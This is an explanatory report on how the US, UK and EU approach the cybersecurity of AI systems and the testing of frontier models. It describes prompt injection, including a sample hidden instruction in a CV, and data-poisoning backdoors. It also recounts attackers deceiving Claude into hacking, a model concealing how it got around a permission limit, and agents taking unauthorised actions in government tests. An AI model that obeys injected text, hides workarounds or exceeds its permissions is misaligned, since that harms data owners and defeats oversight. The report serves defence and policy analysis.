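# Government strategies for the cybersecurity of AI systems and the structured testing of frontier models

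## What are governments trying to protect, and from what?

Government work on the cybersecurity of artificial intelligence includes protecting AI systems from intruders, testing advanced models before their release, and deciding which defenders may use models that can break into software. The United States and the United Kingdom began building public bodies to test models in 2023. The European Union instead passed legislation, the AI Act, in 2024 and added a cybersecurity plan in July 2026. Much of what all three have announced dates from the months after April 2026, when an American company declined to put its newest model on general sale because of what the model could do to other people's software.

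Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available or under development, can search computer code for vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. In some cases they can also write an exploit, a working method of using such a flaw. Models can gain these skills without being trained for them specifically. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical account by staff of the AI company Anthropic, attributes them to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and adds that the gains that help a model patch flaws also help it exploit them. This causes most of the policy difficulty, because the same model is useful to a hospital's security team and to a gang that wants to extort money from the hospital.

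### Three problems under one heading

In their April 2026 article *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, Kertai and Castro divide the field into weaknesses in AI systems and AI tools that people use against other systems. They argue that the US government had worked mainly on the weaknesses and done little about the tools. The division is useful, but it leaves out unrequested actions by AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through many steps with little supervision.

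An attack on an AI system harms its developer or a business that relies on it. Attackers may copy the model weights, the numbers learned in training, and can then run the model without the developer's controls. They may also put false material into the training data, or hide instructions in a web page that the model will later read, a technique called prompt injection.

Attackers can use AI against an organisation that has no AI systems of its own. Developers are responsible for part of the defence, and their safeguards (the refusals, filters, monitoring and account controls around a model) should stop customers from using the model to break into computer systems. The targeted organisation is responsible for the rest and has to keep its software patched.

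An AI agent can cause harm without any attacker if it strays from its task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model withheld that April, gives examples, including one in which the model covered up how it had got around a limit on its permissions. Anthropic judged it the best-aligned model it had trained, but worried about its rare misbehaviour because it was so good at hacking. Before releasing an early version widely to its own staff, the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model would damage internal systems. The remedies for this kind of risk are to limit what an agent can access and have someone monitor it, since vetting customers does not reduce it.

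Policy documents tend to blur these lines. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers poisoned data and prompt injection in the same passage as advice to operators of power grids and hospitals on surviving AI-powered attacks. Real cases blur them too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the company's investigation of criminals who stole another company's keys to an AI service and spent about three weeks using one of them to attack other organisations. The distinction still matters for where the effort goes, because securing a developer's model weights does not protect a hospital with unpatched scanners from an attacker who rents the model through an ordinary account.

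### The life of one vulnerability

OpenBSD is an operating system with a reputation for security. In 1998 its programmers added a feature to the code that handles internet connections, which lets a receiving computer report which stretches of data have arrived and which are missing. The system keeps a list of the gaps. The code checks that the end of each reported stretch is plausible but never checks the start. This oversight looks harmless because the dangerous case requires a number that is both below the start of a gap and above the highest byte received so far, which is impossible.

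But these numbers are 32 bits long and wrap around, like a car's odometer. OpenBSD compared two of them by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign, which works only when they are within 2³¹ of each other. An attacker who sends a start value about 2³¹ away makes both comparisons wrong at once. The system then deletes the only gap on its list, tries to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crashes. For 27 years, anyone who could connect to the machine could crash it this way.

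Mythos Preview discovered the flaw. Carlini and colleagues put the program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gave the model a paragraph of instructions, essentially to find a vulnerability. The model ranked the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain one. Separate copies of the model then each took one file, read the code, ran the program to check suspected vulnerabilities and wrote up what they found. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be.

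The next step is validation. Much of this is automatic for memory errors, because a standard tool reports when a program touches memory it should not. Another copy of the model then filters out flaws that are real but trivial, and people do the remaining work. Anthropic (2026), on its public dashboard of findings in open-source software, counted 37,966 candidates by 2 November 2026; outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. This 94% success rate somewhat overstates the model's performance, because it includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers (the programmers responsible for a piece of software) will probably never fix. The model's severity ratings are even less reliable. Anthropic's hired reviewers agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 early reports. But Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written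 for the security firm VulnCheck, found that among flaws scored by both the model and the maintainers, the model put 91.5% in the top two grades, while the maintainers put 51.3% there.

Finders report confirmed flaws privately to the maintainers, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. By industry convention, they keep a flaw secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws by November. It sent nearly two-thirds of those reports without a check by an outside firm, in some cases because maintainers had asked for them unchecked. That leaves the maintainers, many of them volunteers, to validate those reports. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down by May, according to its progress report that month, *Project Glasswing* (2026).

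According to the same report, a patch for a serious flaw took two weeks on average to write. Models can help with patching, most clearly when the owner of the code also repairs it. Businesses used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source projects move more slowly. Of the 5,087 flaws reported, Anthropic knew of 629 that had a patch.

OpenBSD's maintainers have fixed their bug, but the fix protects only users who have installed it. Mythos Preview makes the delay before installation more dangerous. Attackers can see from a published patch where the flaw was, and Carlini and colleagues report that the model could turn known flaws that many users had yet to patch into working exploits. A capable model makes finding flaws, writing exploits and doing the first round of checking much easier, for attackers as well as defenders. It helps far less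 with the maintainer's judgement, and does almost nothing for the hospital that must find an hour to switch off its laboratory system for the update.

### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations. The company labelled the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, describes attacks on roughly thirty targets, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and reports that a handful of the attacks succeeded.

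The operators chose a target and entered it into their software, which split the attack into small jobs that each looked like routine technical work and gave them to copies of Claude. To get past the model's training, they claimed to work for security firms running defensive tests, so they deceived an AI system before using it to attack other targets. Claude mapped the networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People stepped in to approve the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of what to take. In one sequence, the model worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes.

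Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, a figure it inferred from the volume and speed of requests. The estimate excludes the choice of victims, which people made. The tools were mostly free software that professional testers use every day. Claude's mistakes slowed the attackers. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery, so somebody had to check its results.

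There is reason to be cautious about Anthropic's account of the campaign. The company was the only witness to what happened on its servers, named no victims, and sells the defensive product it recommends. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, has an entry for the campaign, but the entry closely follows Anthropic's account and is not a second source. Later cases give stronger reasons to believe it. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. One group with apparent ties to Russian intelligence used agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. The group planned or carried out operations against more than twenty organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Two months earlier, Microsoft had separately described the group's method of targeting hotel guests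 over Wi-Fi.

These cases were picked because they are the company's most striking, so they are weak evidence of the total number of attacks. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Attacks using AI do happen, but each developer sees only its own customers, and nobody has a good count of the total.

### The model that stayed behind

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model generally. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive use only. About fifty organisations had access by May. This is a form of structured access, in which chosen users work with a model under set conditions. A trusted access programme is a structured access scheme that a developer runs itself to give vetted defenders earlier or less restricted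 use of a cyber-capable model.

The main reason was Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits. Earlier models could find flaws but rarely exploit them. Given flaws in the Firefox browser, the previous Claude produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, also from Anthropic, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say they were most worried by the model's ability to chain exploits into a complete attack. The argument was that defenders needed a head start before other companies built something similar.

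*Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) supports the restriction. The security writer Bruce Schneier is much more critical. His *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) calls the project a fantastic PR move, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details. The objection about details is fair. The point about finding flaws is a weaker criticism, because Anthropic itself says that many public models can find them in large numbers, and it based its decision to restrict Mythos on exploits. The findings of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, fall between these two views. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that AISI found the model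 stronger than its predecessors but unable to attack well-defended networks reliably.

No law required the decision, and a footnote in the system card shows that Anthropic's own safety policy didn't either. On 22 May the company wrote that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a public release of such a model. Eighteen days later it released one, Fable 5, with safeguards that block hacking requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The safeguards may have improved that quickly, but governments had no settled way to check. In July the European Commission complained that access to such models depends on opaque decisions made outside Europe.

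### From Bletchley to the 2026 plans

By then, governments had been building testing bodies for two and a half years. They began with a broad worry about the safety of advanced AI, but the emphasis moved to security, as the names of the institutes show. Pre-release testing, in which a government or outside evaluator examines a model before the public can use it, began in the United States as a voluntary arrangement with two companies. Gold reported in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* that the arrangement expanded to three more in May 2026, when concern over Mythos was at its height and the White House was weighing a formal review.

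| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | The UK hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK and the US each announce an AI Safety Institute. |
| August 2024 | The US institute signs its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. |
| February 2025 | The UK renames its body the AI Security Institute (AISI). |
| June 2025 | The US turns its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). |
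| November 2025 | Anthropic discloses GTG-1002. |
| April 2026 | Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview from general release. |
| May 2026 | CAISI announces agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, having completed more than 40 evaluations. |
| June 2026 | The US president issues Executive Order 14409. It introduces the "covered frontier model", one whose cyber capability passes a threshold set by a classified benchmark. |
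| July 2026 | The European Commission adopts its action plan. |
| August 2026 | The Commission gains powers to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. |
| Last quarter of 2026 | Target date for the EU's guidance on structured access, its testing platform and a first campaign to repair open-source software. |
| 2027 | Target date for an EU capacity to evaluate models. |

### One hospital, three kinds of test

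Officials use the word "testing" for activities that examine different things. A hospital network, for example, might have patient records, a laboratory system and a few dozen scanners, some of which run old software.

A risk evaluation tests what harm a model could do and how well its safeguards hold. The evaluators build a cyber range modelled on the hospital's network. A cyber range is an isolated copy or simulation of a network where attacks and defences can run without touching real systems, so the hospital need not know about the test. The evaluators tell the model to get from a receptionist's computer to the patient records. Then they switch the safeguards on and try to talk or trick their way past them. The results help determine whether the developer should release the model, and to whom.

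Operational testing measures whether the model does a given defensive job well enough to deploy. The hospital's security team wants help finding flaws in the scanners' software and drafting repairs, so the test would measure how many real flaws the model finds, how many false alarms the staff must investigate, and whether a scan for flaws ever knocks a machine out of service. A model can do well in the risk evaluation and badly in operational testing, for instance because safeguards that block an attacker's request also block the security team's. The Commission separates the two because it considers that they need different skills and resources. It has given the testing platform to the EU Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) and the Commission's own research centre, and plans a separate body of evaluators for risk.

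In a simulated cyber exercise, people and organisations practise responding to an invented incident. The exercise may not involve an AI model. For example, the scenario might be that a hospital loses access to its patient records on a Friday evening. The night manager has to decide whether to disconnect the laboratory, who tells ambulances to go elsewhere, and which government agency to call. The exercise may show that only one person can authorise the disconnection, and that nobody can reach her when she is on a flight.

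## What must be done to secure AI systems themselves?

Suppose the hospital also installs an AI assistant, built on a frontier model, that reads referral letters, looks up patient records and drafts replies to doctors. The assistant runs on ordinary computers and needs ordinary protection: patches, passwords, backups and a log of who did what. The model is also exposed to poisoned training data, theft of its weights and prompt injection, and attackers can tamper with the components around it.

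### Four attacks and their defences

Developers train models on text from the web, where anyone can publish. In an attack called data poisoning, someone plants documents that teach a model a hidden habit, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. Souly and colleagues, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), mixed malicious documents into the training data of models of different sizes. About 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish when it read a trigger phrase. The number was nearly the same for a model with 600 million weights and one with 13 billion, although the larger one had learned from more than twenty times as much text. Gibberish is mostly a nuisance, and the experiment did not establish whether so few documents could teach a frontier model something more dangerous.

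Developers can filter their data, but a few hundred poisoned pages are hard to find in an enormous dataset. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), therefore also requires developers to document where public data came from. It assumes that they will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. They should record the address of each page and when they collected it, so that if they later hear about a poisoned website, they can check whether the model was trained on it.

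An attacker who steals a model's weights gets most of what the developer paid for. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in its report *Securing AI Model Weights*. To use a stolen model, the thief needs only its basic design, which the weights may reveal, and computers to run it, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group on protecting weights, points out in the talk *Security* that the thief can also strip out the safety training. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two.

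The size of frontier models helps the defender. The weights fill terabytes, so copying them takes time and produces network traffic that a monitoring system can detect. Most users never need to read the weights, so a developer can keep them behind an interface that returns only the model's answers. The ideas behind a model are harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal them and notes that an employee could reveal some of these ideas in a brief conversation.

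Prompt injection requires no access to the developer. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. A hidden line in a referral letter could similarly tell the hospital's assistant to send patient records to an outside address. To defend against this, developers mark outside text as data and train models to give priority to the owner's instructions. Operators can also restrict what the assistant can do.

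Hardly anyone builds an AI system from scratch. A hospital's supplier, for example, might download a free model, adapt it, and use a dozen software libraries to connect it to the hospital's records. An attacker who alters the model or any of the libraries gets into the finished product. In December 2024, attackers did this to Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition library, by tampering with the automated process that packages new releases. People who installed the affected versions also installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attackers.

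The ETSI standard requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes of model components. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, which lets the recipient check that the file wasn't changed in transit. Hashes would not have helped the users of Ultralytics, because the official release was itself infected. The standard also requires companies to assess outside components before using them and to repeat the evaluations of any released model they plan to use. Repeating an evaluation can expose a model that performs worse than advertised, but it will probably miss a hidden behavior that appears only when someone types the trigger phrase.

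### The British code and the European standard

In January 2025 the UK government published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which it aimed to turn into an international standard. ETSI issued a specification based on the code that April and the full European standard in December. The code and the standard share 13 principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models. The April specification contains 72 provisions (ETSI, 2025).

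Both documents divide the work between developers, who create or adapt a model, "system operators", who put it to use, and "data custodians", who control the data. The hospital is an operator, and also a developer if it adapts the model. As an operator, it must keep an inventory of its AI systems, give the assistant only the permissions it needs, test it before use and log what it does. If the supplier knows of a threat it cannot resolve, it must tell the hospital, which must tell its staff. This is sensible because the supplier cannot know which records the hospital will connect to the assistant.

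The wording is loose on other points. Developers must give confidential weights "proportionate protections", but neither document specifies what kind of attacker these should stop. Both documents recommend independent security testers but don't require them, so a company could follow every compulsory provision without anyone outside the company and its suppliers examining its system.

National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the European standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Adoption does not make the standard law, but a hospital can require it in a contract and hire someone to check compliance against ETSI's assessment guide. The British code has fallen behind the European standard. In *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026), the trade association techUK expected the government to align the two soon, but in May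 the UK government's page for the *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) still listed no update since publication.

### American guidance, mostly in draft

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on two sets of guidelines. The first applies its general Cybersecurity Framework, which many organisations already use to manage risk, to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST took comments until the end of January 2026 and held working sessions in April and May. In mid-November the project's web page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

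The second set should be more practical. NIST has a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which federal agencies have to apply to their own systems. An overlay selects and adapts these controls for a particular use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned overlays, for generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. By early December 2026, NIST had published a concept paper and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive systems, such as those that forecast patient numbers. The hospital's assistant would need the overlays for generative assistants or agents, and NIST had not released a draft of either.

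An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the Cyber AI Profile became the Cyber SI Profile. NIST did not change its older documents, so both names are in use for the same work.

One finished American document is the December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and a hospital's ventilation. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies in several allied countries published this voluntary guidance. Kertai and Castro list continuous monitoring, human oversight and rigorous testing among its principles. The agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions. They also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system, which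 has no standing connection into the plant. An attacker who took over the model could then give the engineers bad advice but could not control the equipment directly.

### What the laws require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, including those that help run critical infrastructure, to make them resistant to outsiders who try to change how they behave. These duties do not apply yet. Where appropriate, they include measures against poisoned data, tampered model components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. A hospital system that ranked emergency patients by urgency would be high-risk, but an assistant that drafts letters probably would not, even if it could open the same records.

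Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the act classes as posing systemic risk. It requires an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure but does not define "adequate". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, gives the details. Signatories state which kinds of attackers they intend to stop, including outside criminals and insiders. They keep a register of every device that holds the model's weights, encrypt the stored copies, screen staff and arrange independent security reviews. The code exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since an attacker would gain little by stealing it.

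The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware products on the EU market, whether or not they contain AI. Manufacturers must assess the risks, design for security and handle vulnerabilities while they support the product. The European Commission expects the act to apply in full by the end of 2027. The act is the EU law most likely to address compromised software components, because manufacturers must identify and document what is in their products. It mostly excludes services that customers use only through a website, which is how many people use frontier models.

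California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering, and penalises them for breaking their own published rules. It sets no minimum level of protection. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, but theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so other thefts need not be reported under that heading. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows much of SB 53 but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates a state office to oversee developers.

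Only the laws are binding without a contract. For high-risk AI systems and for products covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, the company usually does the first check itself.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| UK code and ETSI standard | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Whoever the contract names |
| NIST profile and overlays | Nobody so far, as both are drafts | Nobody |
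| CISA and NSA guidance | Nobody | The operator |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems, in future | Usually the provider first, then national authorities |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The Commission, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and hardware products, in stages until the end of 2027 | Usually the manufacturer first, then national authorities |
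| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | California's attorney general |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from January 2027 | New York's new office and attorney general |

### RAND's five levels

Terms like "adequate" and "proportionate" mean little until someone specifies the attacker. RAND's 2024 report does this for model weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff of frontier AI companies. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from one co-author's security company. They then estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. Each of the report's five security levels describes a system that can probably stop attackers up to a certain strength.

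| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Comparable effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading cyber power on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
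| 5 | A leading cyber power on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

At the third level, a company keeps all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and gives few people access to them. Researchers work with the model through interfaces that make copying difficult. The company watches for employees who might steal the weights or let someone else in, and pays outsiders to attack it the way a criminal group would. Much of this is inconvenient for researchers, who are used to moving models around freely, and according to Thiergart, some still had weights on their laptops in 2025.

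The ratings are informed guesses. RAND averaged the experts' estimates, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. The scale also measures attackers by people and money, and models such as Mythos Preview change what a given sum can buy. Ten people with $1 million and a model that writes exploits are a stronger team than the same ten people were in 2024. A company that reached the third level in 2024 may now fall below it, even with the same defenses.

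None of the laws above requires a RAND level. Drafts of the EU's code of practice set the third level as a minimum, but the final version lets each company define its own security goal. Some developers have voluntarily gone further. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended the second level for models that could give substantial help with cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protections that aimed to stop most non-state attackers. These protections did not cover sophisticated insiders, so they fell short of RAND's third level in at least that respect.

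Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier companies were finishing the second level and moving towards the third. This was her impression, and no company publishes enough to confirm it. She thought no company could reach the fifth level on its own. It might require disconnecting the systems that hold the weights from outside networks, and she did not know whether a company could still serve customers from those systems. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* now provides a first set of detailed requirements. For now, a state that badly wants a particular model's weights can probably get them.

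### Can anyone eliminate prompt injection?

Security engineers have dealt with a similar problem before in SQL injection, where a visitor to a website types a database command into a box meant for a name, and the database runs it. The fix is to tell the database in advance which part of a request is the command and which part is data, so that whatever the visitor types is treated as data. The fix took years to spread, and David C recalls that the attacks peaked around 2010, after a decade of break-ins.

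Language models have no equivalent of this separation. The owner's instructions and the referral letter reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next. Training can make the model more likely to follow the owner's instructions but can't guarantee that it will. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He compares the model to a confused deputy, a trusted program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority, and argues that a language model is "inherently confusable". Filters that block known phrases do little to help, because an attacker can always reword the instruction.

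Experiments support him. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks got through. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, as a real attacker would, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. A supplier's claim that its product blocks 99% of attacks therefore means little if the product was tested only against a fixed list of attacks.

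Changing the design of the whole system works better. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system that divides the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads the untrusted letter and extracts what the program needs, but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks forbidden steps, such as sending patient records to an address that appeared in the letter. In a standard test, the protected system completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected one. A malicious letter can still cause a false summary, and somebody has to write the rules about which data may go where.

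A simpler rule, which David C takes from a social media discussion, is that a model reading a stranger's text should have only that stranger's privileges. Under this rule, the hospital's assistant could not open patient records while reading a letter from outside, although the hospital bought it in large part to do this. The news site The Record notes that the rule's author admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

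Restricting privileges also helps with attacks that do not fit the definition of prompt injection. In August 2026 Willison discussed a case in which Claude detected that an attack had compromised its environment and tried to shut down the malicious program. An automatic safety check had let the program start, but then blocked Claude from stopping it. A reader pointed out that Claude had never followed an instruction from the attacker's website. For both kinds of attack, Willison's advice is to run agents in an isolated environment, restrict their network access, monitor them and keep passwords and keys out of their reach.

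Regulation cannot eliminate prompt injection, so a law requiring models to be immune to it would either ban them or encourage false claims. The Cyber Resilience Act comes close to such a law, because it requires products to have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. Since this requirement depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment, it more plausibly means that the manufacturer must show it has limited the damage. A literal reading would exclude almost any assistant that takes in outside text.

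The ETSI standard handles the problem better, although it mentions prompt injection only in its introduction and leaves it out of the examples of attacks that developers should plan for. Its provisions on minimal permissions, logs and warnings about unresolved threats are the right ones and are easy to check. An inspector can read the assistant's settings to see whether it can send records outside the hospital without a person's approval, and can search the logs for the failed attempts that David C expects an attacker to make while refining the wording. The rules on protecting weights don't help here, because the attacker never touches the weights. If the hospital cannot accept the remaining risk, David C advises that the job may not suit a language model.

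## Which public bodies coordinate the response, and how do they divide the work?

If a stranger's letter tricks the hospital's assistant into leaking patient records, the officials who tested the model before its release probably work for a different body from those who will help contain the leak. Both groups may lack the power to fine the hospital or the model's developer. The United States relies mostly on voluntary cooperation from companies, as does the United Kingdom until Parliament passes a pending bill. The European Union has more legal power over developers than either country, but it shares the rest of the work with 27 national governments.

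| Job | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets policy | The White House | Ministers, with a new Cabinet committee on AI | The Commission, with member states |
| Tests models | CAISI, and the NSA for the classified benchmark | AISI | Mostly outside evaluators, though the AI Office can demand access |
| Warns operators | CISA | NCSC | ENISA and national authorities |
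| Handles incidents | CISA for civilian agencies, the NSA and the military for their own networks | NCSC, with the Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3) inside government | National response teams, and CERT-EU for the EU's own institutions |
| Can compel | CISA, over civilian federal agencies, and some sector regulators | Regulators of essential services | The AI Office, over model providers, and national authorities, over operators |

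### American agencies and their volunteers

The US president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies until 2 July for most of the defensive work and until 1 August to arrange the assessment and sharing of new models.

CISA protects the civilian side of the federal government. Under the order, it issues binding operational directives, which civilian agencies must follow, and helps smaller organisations, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get defensive tools. These can include covered frontier models where appropriate. The military and the committee that oversees secret government networks look after their own systems.

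The Treasury leads a clearinghouse in which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate their searches for software flaws, check the results and decide which patches should go out first. The order gives no reason for assigning this job to a finance ministry.

The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect secret networks, has the most influence over developers. It develops the classified benchmark with the Treasury and CISA, and its director decides which models count as covered frontier models. The National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity, has a say in the directives, the clearinghouse and the benchmark but leads none of them. NIST has only a consulting role, through the Commerce Secretary. The order does not mention CAISI, NIST's civilian testing centre, so CAISI and the NSA work under separate arrangements.

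Participation is voluntary for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold. It can then give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and help choose those partners. An earlier draft of the order would have allowed 90 days, according to press reports cited by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group. An American hospital can join the clearinghouse and ask CISA for tools, but the order does not require it to report an incident or install a patch.

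The order gives officials little new power to compel anyone outside government. It expressly denies them authority to create a licensing or clearance system for new models. It directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws. The defensive programmes depend on money from Congress.

The agencies had to work out much of the design. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy asked who would govern the clearinghouse, which companies and operators would join it, and how officials would choose trusted partners. It also pointed out that the clearinghouse resembles an information-sharing centre that the administration recommended in July 2025. The Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the National Cyber Director would have led that centre, so a similar job went to a different department within a year.

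The Washington think tank CSIS supports the clearinghouse and the 30-day review, but its *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* also describes the existing security rules for American infrastructure as fragmented and slow to keep up with the technology. It recommends that CISA design a national system for tracking breaches, to help officials recognise similar attacks and decide which patches matter most. CISA would later hand routine data collection to a new federally funded research centre. CSIS also wants Congress to require thorough checks of government and civilian networks, or at least reward them. These measures would fill a gap, because a clearinghouse for flaws does not identify the hospitals or other organisations that attackers have already broken into.

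### British expertise and an unfinished bill

The UK divides the technical work among three bodies. AISI tests models. The NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organisations and helps the victims of serious attacks. GC3 coordinates the defence of the government's own computers. None of them regulates AI companies, and developers give AISI access to their models voluntarily.

The NCSC's advice is the part of the response a hospital is most likely to see. On 1 October 2026, the NCSC published guidance on how to prepare for, reduce the risk of and recover from highly disruptive attacks, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). The recovery advice covers the first response, restoring a minimum level of service, and the longer rebuilding. For a hospital, the minimum might mean running the emergency department and laboratory while the appointments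 system stays off.

On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that he, the security minister and the minister for cyber security would lead the use of frontier models to find weaknesses in government systems, as part of a wider set of measures. Infosecurity Magazine reported that GC3 had already run internal events where staff used such models to find more than 400 flaws, which were then patched. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* puts the total from two pilot schemes at more than 1,000. Narayan also said that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. These are the government's own figures, and they cover repairs to public systems, where the government can rely on its own staff.

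Narayan asked the NCSC, AISI and the department responsible for digital policy to work out how to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents. AISI had recorded agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol taking unauthorised actions during its cyber tests, but found no real-world harm, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

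The speech contained few firm commitments. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told ITPro that it included no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on AI developers. She added that incident reporting might apply only to the victims, the operators of essential services, and not to the AI companies. A week later the government partly addressed her criticism by proposing a change to the law.

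The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates rules that have applied to essential services since 2018. It brings data centres and managed IT providers under those rules, raises the fines, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. In September ministers widened the information that organisations must consider when deciding whether an incident is reportable (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*).

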